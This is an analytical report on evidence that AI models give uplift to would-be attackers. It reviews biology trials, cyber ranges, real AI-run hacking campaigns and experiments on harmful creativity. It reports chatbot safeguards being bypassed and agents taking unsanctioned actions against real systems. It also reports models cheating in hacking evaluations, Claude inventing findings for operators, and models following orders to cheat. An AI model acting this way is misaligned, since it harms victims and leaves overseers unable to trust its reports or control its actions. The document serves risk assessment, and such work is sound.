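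Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 classifies the model this way, explaining that it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic found the decision much less clear for Mythos 5, and rated the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model. In July 2025, OpenAI also began to treat its ChatGPT agent as having reached a threshold for high capability in biology. It did so as a precaution, without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

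Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed CB-1, and applied the safeguards anyway. That is a sensible way to run a safety policy, but it means that a company can announce that a model has reached CB-1 when nobody has shown that people with a science degree can do what the definition describes.

The 2026 trials could not have shown whether a model helps beginners enough to reach CB-1, because most participants had doctorates. Anthropic relies on indirect evidence instead. It regards a median expert rating of 2 or more as a meaningful sign of CB-1, reasoning that a model must be able to give the guidance of a typical expert before it can help a beginner that much. But that ability is not sufficient, since a beginner may be unable to use such guidance.

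Anthropic has also changed CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. In April 2026 it admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed the threshold, since they make expert teams more productive in general. It said it had meant a much bigger improvement, like having a world-leading expert always on hand, and would probably rewrite the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold. Clarifying a vague rule is reasonable, but doing so just as the company's models approach the threshold is awkward. It also makes decisions from before and after the change harder to compare.

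Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have. Each model does a little better than the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The arithmetic of the 18 errors partly supports this doubt. If a plan succeeds only when everything in it is right, a tester who looks only for successful plans will find none until shortly before they become common. Counting errors gives more warning, if the marking scheme includes the errors that matter.

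### Novices and the human as the weak link

Amodei worries more about people without doctorates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one longer computer task, either with AI or with only the internet. Those with AI could use several leading models from 2025 at once, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

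AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a relative uplift of about 3.4 and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points. That is a large gain, but these novices still got more than four in five answers wrong. The headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and they grow faster than accuracy does.

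On the practical virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for specialists. Novices with AI also beat the specialists on two of the three other tests that allowed the comparison. The specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time, but a novice who can match them even under that time limit has gained a lot.

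More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On another set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. Novices clearly outscored the best model on only one test, which consisted of very hard short-answer questions. But a few novices had found questions from that test posted in full online, so that result may not be reliable.

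A person using AI can score lower than the model would alone if they prompt it badly, choose a weaker model, or overrule it. Suppose a model is right half the time and a novice alone is right 5% of the time. If the novice ignores the model on a random half of the questions, accuracy drops from 50% to 27.5%. Overruling the model helps only on questions where the person is more likely to be right, and a novice seldom knows which those are. In the study, 83% of participants with AI tried to check its answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better.

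With real plans, however, deferring to the model can be a mistake. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while users who lacked that skill carried the errors forward. Trusting a model that is usually right is a good strategy on a quiz, where each correct answer adds to the score. But a plan with many essential steps fails if any one of them is wrong, so someone has to find the last few errors, and that takes knowledge a novice lacks.

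People also overestimate how well they are doing. When novices said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%, so AI improved their judgement a little. But AI also made people more confident in general, and an overconfident plotter may act on a plan that cannot work, which could still hurt people.

If the user is the main limit on how much AI improves a harmful plan, a model's benchmark score exaggerates what a novice can get out of it, which is reassuring for now. But users could reduce this limit with practice and by letting the model do more of the work. In the virology trial, Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the 4.3 of the biologists who used it. Its protocols were as good as those of the middle and upper part of that group. A trained biologist apparently added little to the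 newest model when writing such a protocol.

### Whether everything was already online

When sceptics pointed to search engines, Amodei answered that some key steps are not online. Another answer is that the hard part is finding the pieces, choosing between them and fitting them together, even when every piece is public.

In a test described in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got past the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and obtained feasible attack plans from each in less than 12 hours. The information was not new, but GAO judged that the chatbots had put together in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

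The test had no comparison group, so the weeks or months are an estimate. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that the investigators tried each chatbot only once. GAO confirmed that the plans were feasible by doing its own research and consulting experts. An attacker would find it difficult to check a plan this way, and without checking would not know whether it was good or only looked good. The test shows that public chatbots could produce such plans in spring 2026, but not how much better the plans were than what an attacker could produce without them.

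Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that assembly is hard. Their comparison group could search the same internet and had plenty of time, but still got only about 5% of answers right. The virology trial also suggests this, because biologists with doctorates did significantly better with Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, even though the procedure was already published.

A task in the novice study suggests that AI helps with one part of the assembly, finding the right source. In a long virology exercise, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices with AI scored 53% and novices without it 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that AI's advantage disappeared because nobody had to find the right source any more. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the models did not receive the paper,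 some of them refused to help, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

If the explanation is right, it partly supports the sceptics. Someone who already has the right document may gain little from a chatbot, at least one from 2025, but most attackers do not start with the right document. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, plans made with AI were materially better than plans made with internet search in only one of four fields, which also gives the sceptics some support. Their objection is strong for simple attacks, because there is little information to assemble, and gets weaker as a plan draws on more specialities.

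Sceptics can also argue that saving time changes little for a determined attacker, who has months to search. That may be true of a disciplined group, but it is less convincing for the people Amodei has in mind, who lack discipline as well as knowledge and might give up during a long search but not during an afternoon with a chatbot. None of these trials tested this, because the researchers paid or asked participants to keep going.

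## What changes when the helper does not tire

A chatbot does not lose patience with someone who keeps getting stuck, and it answers within seconds. An AI agent can also work for hours unsupervised, in as many copies as its user can pay for. These four advantages help in different situations. Patience and speed help anyone who wants advice, whatever the crime. Unsupervised work helps only where AI can do the job itself, which for now is mostly on a computer. Running many copies lets many people each have an adviser, and in cybercrime it also lets one person have many workers.

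Cybercrime is therefore the best test of premise 2. It is also easier to study than biological attacks, because researchers can build a network and let people or agents break into it.

### Patience with beginners

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much chatbots help people with limited hacking skills. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on a randomised trial of 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half of them could use AI, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants faced three simulated attacks, each made up of a chain of tasks that covered the attack from start to finish.

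At every skill level, AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with a technical background. RAND calls this limited evidence, and its trial was small. If a fifth of novices could finish unaided, reliably detecting an 18-point rise would take about 100 novices in each group. RAND had fewer than 80 people in each group, including those with a technical background.

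The larger gain for novices may be an example of *skill-levelling*, in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers by helping the weaker ones more. Other studies of AI have found this effect. But the task was easy, so technical participants may just have had less room to improve. On the harder attacks, nearly everyone failed, so there was no gap to narrow.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this *onboarding* uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. This is the closest thing to a test of whether a patient helper stops an undisciplined person from giving up. The result suggests that it does, at least early on, although RAND could not separate the effect of motivation from that of skills. Because AI may keep people from giving up, RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent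 attackers.

The chatbots were also less accommodating than assumed in premise 2. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

The evidence that AI made people faster is weaker still. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they were probably slow, and their times would make AI look less helpful than it was.

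### When AI does the work itself

All the models in the trial are now out of date. In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, even technical participants with a chatbot had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours.

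By the retest, the models were better and no longer had to work through a person who might misunderstand the advice or give up. The retest cannot show how much each change contributed, but the result fits the pattern in biology, where novices using a model often scored lower than the model did alone.

Despite the title, no novices took part in the retest. RAND's researchers gave the instructions, and they knew what the challenges were and what success looked like. At least one model also used progress that another model had made on the same target. Still, the instructions were so simple that it is hard to see what a novice would have got badly wrong, except perhaps installing the software.

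Developers have since released much stronger models. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Digital Today reported that even GPT-5.5, a model from the spring, took just over 10 minutes on a task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times as fast, but on a single task, and GPT-5.5 still failed more than a quarter of the time on AISI's hardest set.

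Speed matters more in hacking than in most crimes because attackers are often racing defenders. Getting an answer in ten minutes saves a plotter an afternoon, but a hacker who gets through a network overnight may finish before anyone at the company looks at the alerts.

### Campaigns that AI largely carried out

Anthropic reported two major cases in 2025 in which people used Claude to carry out attacks. In the first, which it identified in June, a criminal used Claude to break into organisations and extort them. People still directed that operation closely.

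According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

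The figure of 80% to 90% understates the people's role because it leaves out the strategic decisions, such as which organisations to attack, when to go ahead and what to steal. The group had also built the system that divided the work among many copies of Claude, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards. Anthropic writes that less experienced groups could now mount attacks like this. That may be true, but the case shows only what a well-resourced group could do.

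Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, claiming to have obtained login details that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Many kinds of attackers worked this way by 2026. A Russian-linked espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and when security products detected its tools, AI agents rebuilt them without waiting for a person. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider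 and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, they went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Smaller groups managed a lot too. Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and had AI agents that kept looking for software flaws while the hackers were away. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran that campaign for a month entirely on stolen access to AI.

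One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but the evidence is mixed. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, and the activist could manage a whole system of agents. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, but these cases, like other real ones, include no comparison case without AI, and Anthropic picked the most notable ones.

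Anthropic analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised AI's work rather than by their technical skill. Mishcon's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was still making hacking tools, which 67.3% of the accounts did. Many malicious users may therefore still be using AI to make tools, and agents that run whole attacks may be less typical than the published cases suggest.

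Officials were slower to see an effect on the number of attacks. At the start of November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said attackers had gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but were not exploiting new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is what one would expect if AI mainly supplies labour, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks people would have carried out without AI.

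### The December 2026 test

AISI tracks the length of hacking task that AI models can complete unaided 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The length would nearly triple in a year at the earlier rate and grow almost sixfold at the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

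These estimates depend partly on how much money is spent running the model. AISI had capped how much text a model could process in each attempt, and has since found that raising such caps lets agents solve harder tasks. It has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which may have inflated some scores.

For a more realistic test, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that represented a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2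 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

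Twelve successes in twelve runs are the best evidence that AI can now do long, skilled and unsupervised work for an attacker. The true success rate on this network could still be as low as about 78%, and other networks might be easier or harder. At the median price, a hundred runs would cost about $17,000, and someone with enough computing power could start them all on the same day.

The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. It is unclear how much the error helped.

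The safeguards will matter less once open-weight models catch up. AISI found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, anyone could become able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra sometime between about March and June 2027. But AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

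### Why the missing defenders matter

Patience helps most when a failed attempt has no consequences. Suppose each attempt to get past an obstacle has a one in ten chance of working. A person who gives up after three tries has about a 27% chance of succeeding, while an AI agent that makes 22 tries has about a 90% chance.

Now suppose each failed try has a one in five chance of alerting a defender, who then ends the attack. The person's chance of success falls only slightly, to about 22%. The agent's falls to about 36%, and more tries can't raise it. In this example, persistence adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of success when there is a defender, but more than triples it when there isn't.

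Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so twenty tries by an agent may achieve less than twenty tries by different people.

AISI's ranges have had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so their results probably overstate what a tireless attacker could do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also suggests this. The model succeeded in all of the individual tests of network attack but in only 52% of those on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It also did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. That seems to conflict with its success on Zero Energy, but the two evaluators may have used different standards for "hardened", which has no fixed meaning.

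Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders can use AI too, so a fair test would have to give it to both sides.

### Whether "uplift" still fits

OpenAI defines its highest threshold for hacking partly by how little the user has to contribute. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI considers its own December result consistent with the rating for both Astra models.

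Paskov and colleagues describe uplift studies as measuring how access to AI affects human performance. That description fits poorly when a person only types a goal and waits. Comparing the result with what the person could do alone still makes sense, but the measured uplift then reflects their unaided ability more than how well they use the model.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time no matter who starts it. A novice who never succeeds alone gains 90 percentage points, and a specialist who succeeds 60% of the time alone gains 30. Relative uplift is infinite for the novice and 1.5 for the specialist. The two now perform equally well, which is the limit of skill-levelling. Another trial with novices and specialists would therefore add little to a test of the agent alone. Vaccaro and colleagues already recommend including such a test as a third condition.

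A success rate also doesn't measure how many attempts a person can make. Suppose a hacker working by hand attacks two organisations a month and gets into one. With agents, the same hacker attacks 30 a month and gets into six. The success rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, so a researcher who counted only successes per attempt would conclude that AI had made the hacker worse, even though there are now six victims a month instead of one. For attackers who use agents, researchers should report successes per month or per dollar alongside the success rate.

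In the real cases, people have done more than supply a goal. They set up systems of agents, chose between targets and decided what to do with stolen data. "Uplift" still describes what those people gained, even though the term fits the December test poorly.

### What people still have to do

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Someone still has to want the attack and choose a victim, though that choice can be as simple as "attack as many companies as possible".

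Checking an agent's work is harder to hand over than the work itself. If an operator needs ten minutes to review every two hours of an agent's work, one operator can keep up with at most 12 agents. Beyond that, the operator has to hire people, check less or rely on other agents to do the checking. A thief who wants any valuable data can tolerate some missed mistakes, but a spy who needs reliable information about one ministry cannot, so extra agents are more useful to indiscriminate criminals than to attackers with a precise aim.

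Unsupervised agents may also do things nobody asked for. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. An attacker who only wants to cause damage might not mind, but one who wants to stay unnoticed or avoid a particular country's systems would have to watch the agents more closely, and so could run fewer of them.

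Breaking in is also rarely the whole crime. Extortionists need victims to pay, and spies need someone to use what they steal. AI can help by drafting the demands and sorting the documents, but it cannot make a company pay.

Most of the advantage of a tireless AI adviser disappears in a physical attack, because running more copies of it does not speed up the attacker's manual work.

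## Whether AI supplies ideas that attackers lack

Premise 3 is that AI gives attackers ideas they would not otherwise have had. For this to matter, attackers must lack ideas and AI must be able to supply good ones. Researchers studied how people think up new ways to do harm long before chatbots existed, and their work is mostly about whether attackers lack ideas.

### Malevolent creativity

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both original and effective, and they long treated creativity as a good thing. In *Malevolent Creativity*, Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley (2008) pointed out that people can also use creativity to harm others on purpose. The term "malevolent creativity" covers malicious pranks as well as terrorism.

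Researchers often measure malevolent creativity by describing an unfair situation, such as a neighbour who refuses to pay for work, and asking people for original ways to take revenge. People score higher when they feel angry, threatened or excluded, according to the review *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (2025). Matthijs Baas, who studied the effect of threat, warned in PsyPost's *Social threat unlocks the dark side of creativity, study finds* (2019) that it was "a big leap" from such tasks to the real world.

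The review gives good reasons for that caution. People's scores on these tests correlate only weakly (between 0.14 and 0.36) with how often they report such behaviour in daily life. In one study, police officers in a maximum-security prison thought of better harmful ideas than the prisoners. Evidently, many people can think of original ways to hurt others without ever acting on them, and others commit serious crimes without much originality.

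Organisations may need new ideas more than individuals do. Paul Gill and colleagues argue in *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations* (2013) that terrorist groups both imitate and innovate, and ask what leads them to innovate. Innovation may begin when a group asks whether it is satisfied with a method it already uses, an idea that GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, attributes to Gill and the terrorism scholar Brian Jenkins.

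Rasmussen and Hafez (2010), in *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, report a similar conclusion from a workshop where experts compared seven cases. Groups mostly innovated to solve a problem, such as new security measures, usually by gradually combining earlier innovations. The experts also agreed that larger or richer groups find it easier to innovate, so the groups best able to use a new idea often also have the most members who could come up with it themselves.

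### Most attackers copy

One objection to premise 3 is that attackers seldom need new ideas, because they can copy methods that have worked before. Guns and bombs dominate CSIS's count of attacks. *Predicting Novel Terrorism*, by Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, examined 93,110 terrorist attacks from 2005 to 2016 and classed only 3,111 of them, about 3%, as novel. An attack counted as novel if nobody had used the same combination of weapon type, attack type and target type in that country since 1970.

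Even that figure probably overstates how often attackers invent methods, since a method that is common in one country counts as novel the first time someone uses it in another. But the categories are broad, so new variations on a familiar method don't count as novel.

If attackers copy familiar methods because they cannot think of anything better, AI could change their behaviour. But they have little reason to look for something better. In the database, about 90% of attacks by known groups count as successful, and novel attacks succeeded no more often than others. The 90% figure leaves out most plots that police stopped early, so it overstates how well familiar methods work.

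Novelty could still matter a great deal when it occurs. Lampe and colleagues found that, among attacks by known groups, novel ones killed 55% more people and wounded 78% more, after adjusting for region, year, attack type and target type. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 107% more. The comparison also doesn't show that novelty caused the extra deaths. A group that tries something new may also plan more carefully or have more money, and the analysis did not adjust for either.

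Novel methods also have a disadvantage, because an attacker who copies a proven method at least knows that it has worked before. Logan, Damadzic and colleagues found in *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks* that constraints inside a group encourage novel tactics but can also make attacks fail.

### Recombining, adapting and inventing

"New ideas" can mean recombinations, adaptations or inventions. A cook who combines two familiar dishes is recombining known material, one who changes a recipe to suit a small oven and a guest's allergy is adapting it, and one who discovers a new way to preserve food is inventing. Premise 3 sounds most alarming if it means invention, but an attacker could benefit from any of the three.

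The public evidence on misuse mostly shows adaptation. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke studied how supporters of the Islamic State discuss AI. They found few discussions of attack planning, and in those, supporters typically used AI as other people do, to break complicated existing knowledge into manageable steps. Other militants have used AI to solve practical problems. There is also some evidence of recombination, because GAO's investigators got chatbots to assemble feasible plans from existing information. But assembling scattered facts about a known method is a lesser achievement than combining methods in a way nobody has tried.

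There is less evidence that AI produces new ideas for attacks, and it comes mainly from hacking tests such as AISI's in December, in which the models built some of their own tools. The NCSC had not seen real attackers use AI to exploit new kinds of weakness.

Finding no novel plots among the known violent ones would not prove much. Suppose 3.3% of plots are novel without AI, as in the data from Lampe and colleagues, and AI doubles that share. A sample of twelve plots, the number ICCT analysed, would still have a 44% chance of containing no novel plot.

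### Experiments on harmful ideas

A few researchers have tested directly whether AI makes people's harmful ideas more original. In *AI Made Me Do It?*, a conference poster from around 2024, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues asked 180 people to devise a prank against a fictional rival team that had threatened them. Participants had five minutes to prepare with a chatbot, a talking AI avatar or only a digital notebook. The people with the notebook produced the most harmful pranks, although the researchers had expected AI to make the pranks more harmful.

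Safeguards probably explain much of this. In a related set of studies, *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity* (2025), Hunter and Elson found that a constrained AI tool suppressed harmful ideas. They concluded that AI's effect on novelty and harm depends on how constrained it is. The reassuring result may therefore not apply to an open-weight model whose refusals a user has removed.

The ideas also varied with how people used the AI. Those who used it to gather information had more original ideas, and those who used it to evaluate their ideas had more harmful ones. Participants seem to have chosen how to use it, so these patterns may reflect differences between the people who chose each use. Still, they suggest that AI might contribute more by informing and criticising a person's ideas than by supplying its own.

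An attacker also has to be willing to act on an idea. In *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2026), people gave malevolent planning tasks to an AI agent that sometimes went against or beyond their intentions. Their willingness to act on its output depended heavily on whether it had behaved as they expected. If this holds for real attackers, they may distrust an agent that departs from their plan, even when its idea is better.

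### Good ideas and good results

There is more research on harmless ideas, and it gives a better picture of what AI can contribute. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for new products with ideas from GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Potential customers said they were more likely to buy the products GPT-4 proposed. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top 10%, although people judged them slightly less novel.

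Having many ideas helps a company because it can throw away the bad ones and keep the best. An attacker can do the same only if they can tell which ideas are good. Terwiesch and colleagues could ask customers, but a plotter cannot run a survey, and the 2025 review of malevolent creativity notes that people are generally poor at selecting their own best ideas.

Experts can find it difficult too. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for research on language models. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from either a human expert or an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote up the results, which other experts scored without knowing where the idea had come from. The table compares these scores with the ones reviewers gave the ideas before they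 were carried out.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores fell significantly more once people did. They ended up lower than the human ideas, though with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance when each project counts once.

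The trials of harmful plans stop at the stage where AI's ideas looked best, so they overstate uplift if experts overrate AI-assisted attack plans in the same way. The comparison is limited because Si and colleagues did not let participants change the central method of an idea. A real plotter could fix a bad idea along the way, perhaps with AI's help.

The model is also old. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes the pattern of novel but less feasible ideas as a finding of early studies, in which researchers just asked a model for ideas. Newer agents can run experiments on a computer before they recommend anything. That should narrow the gap in fields like the one Si and colleagues studied, but it would help less with ideas that someone has to test by hand.

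### Many users, similar ideas

AI's ideas also tend to resemble one another. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's product ideas covered a narrower range than the students' ideas, and they got the same result when they reanalysed three earlier studies. More recent models produced a wider range of ideas than GPT-4, but still a narrower one than people did. Combining ideas from several companies' models, or telling a model to answer as different kinds of people, brought the range almost up to the human level.

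Other research casts doubt on how well this works. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that spreading users across providers does not restore the lost diversity. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) asked 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 for unusual uses of everyday objects, then measured how much answers from different providers' models differed in meaning. On a scale where zero means equivalent answers, the average difference fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For 100 ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

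Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but their measurements do not show this. Two models can both get better at finding unusual uses and still find the same ones. A newer model can also produce more varied ideas than its predecessor, as Terwiesch and colleagues found, even if those ideas overlap more with its competitors'. If the overlap keeps growing, combining several companies' models will add less variety than it used to.

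The similarity of AI-generated ideas could help defenders when the ideas are harmful. Would-be attackers who ask similar models similar questions will tend to get similar suggestions, and defenders can ask those models the same questions. But if a model does produce a dangerous new idea, it may also give that idea to many people. An attacker who wants more original ideas can also try asking for many more of them. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000, the AI's ideas were nearly as varied as people's, though some kinds of ideas that people had explored remained hard to get from the AI.

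### The comparison with mathematics

AI's results in mathematics are evidence that it can do more than repeat what people have written. In 2025, Si and colleagues cited AI systems that had already developed new algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and found optimal constructions for open mathematical problems. In 2026, AI produced original mathematics at the highest level, which makes it harder to dismiss Amodei's worry that AI might discover new ways to do harm.

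But in mathematics, unlike most other fields, a computer can often check an answer at once, so an AI can try an enormous number of ideas and quickly discard those that fail. Developers can also train models on problems whose answers a computer can mark. And a correct proof is the finished result, whereas someone still has to carry out an attack after thinking of it.

When ideas are slow and risky to test, having more of them is of little use without a way to rule most of them out. Suppose that one in 1,000 promising ideas works. A computer that can check each in a second will get through all of them in about 17 minutes, but a person who has to spend 100 hours on each, as in the study by Si and colleagues, will need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. Testing a harmful idea in the physical world also takes materials and can injure the attacker or attract the police.

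AI may become better at ruling out bad ideas. In the same example, if it could reject 99% of them without losing the good one, about 11 ideas would remain, and a person could test them all in roughly half a working year. Models can already reason their way to abandoning a hopeless proof, and the same reasoning might help them recognise hopeless plans. So far, though, Anthropic's specialists have found the models weak at judging plans.

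AI's inventive ability is most likely to transfer to hacking, where an agent can test an idea on a computer and see at once whether it worked. In the physical sciences, it would help states and well-funded groups first, because they have the laboratories and experts to test its ideas. A lone attacker would usually do better to copy an old method than to rely on a new one they couldn't test.

There is still no direct evidence of invention by AI models in biology and chemistry. By September 2026, none of Anthropic's specialists had given a model their top rating, which is reserved for rare insights. But models are improving so quickly that these ratings are a poor guide to what the models of 2027 will be able to invent.

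## Whether AI helps where people would refuse

Premise 4 compares AI with people, so a proper test has to give both the same request. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers gave people and language models the same kinds of instructions to cheat for small sums of money and compared how often each carried them out.

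### Orders to cheat

In one task, a player sees ten rolls of a die and reports them, earning one cent for a reported one and up to six cents for a reported six, so a player can earn more by lying. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for an agent to do the reporting for them. They then gave these instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 975 other people, who earned money for following them. In the other task, which resembled a tax return, the agent declared somebody's earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross.

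Some instructions asked for outright cheating, either by reporting a six every time in the die game or by declaring no income in the tax task. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax task. In the die game, the researchers also swapped the instructions, giving people those meant for machines and machines those meant for people. The gap remained, so it did not come from how the instructions were worded.

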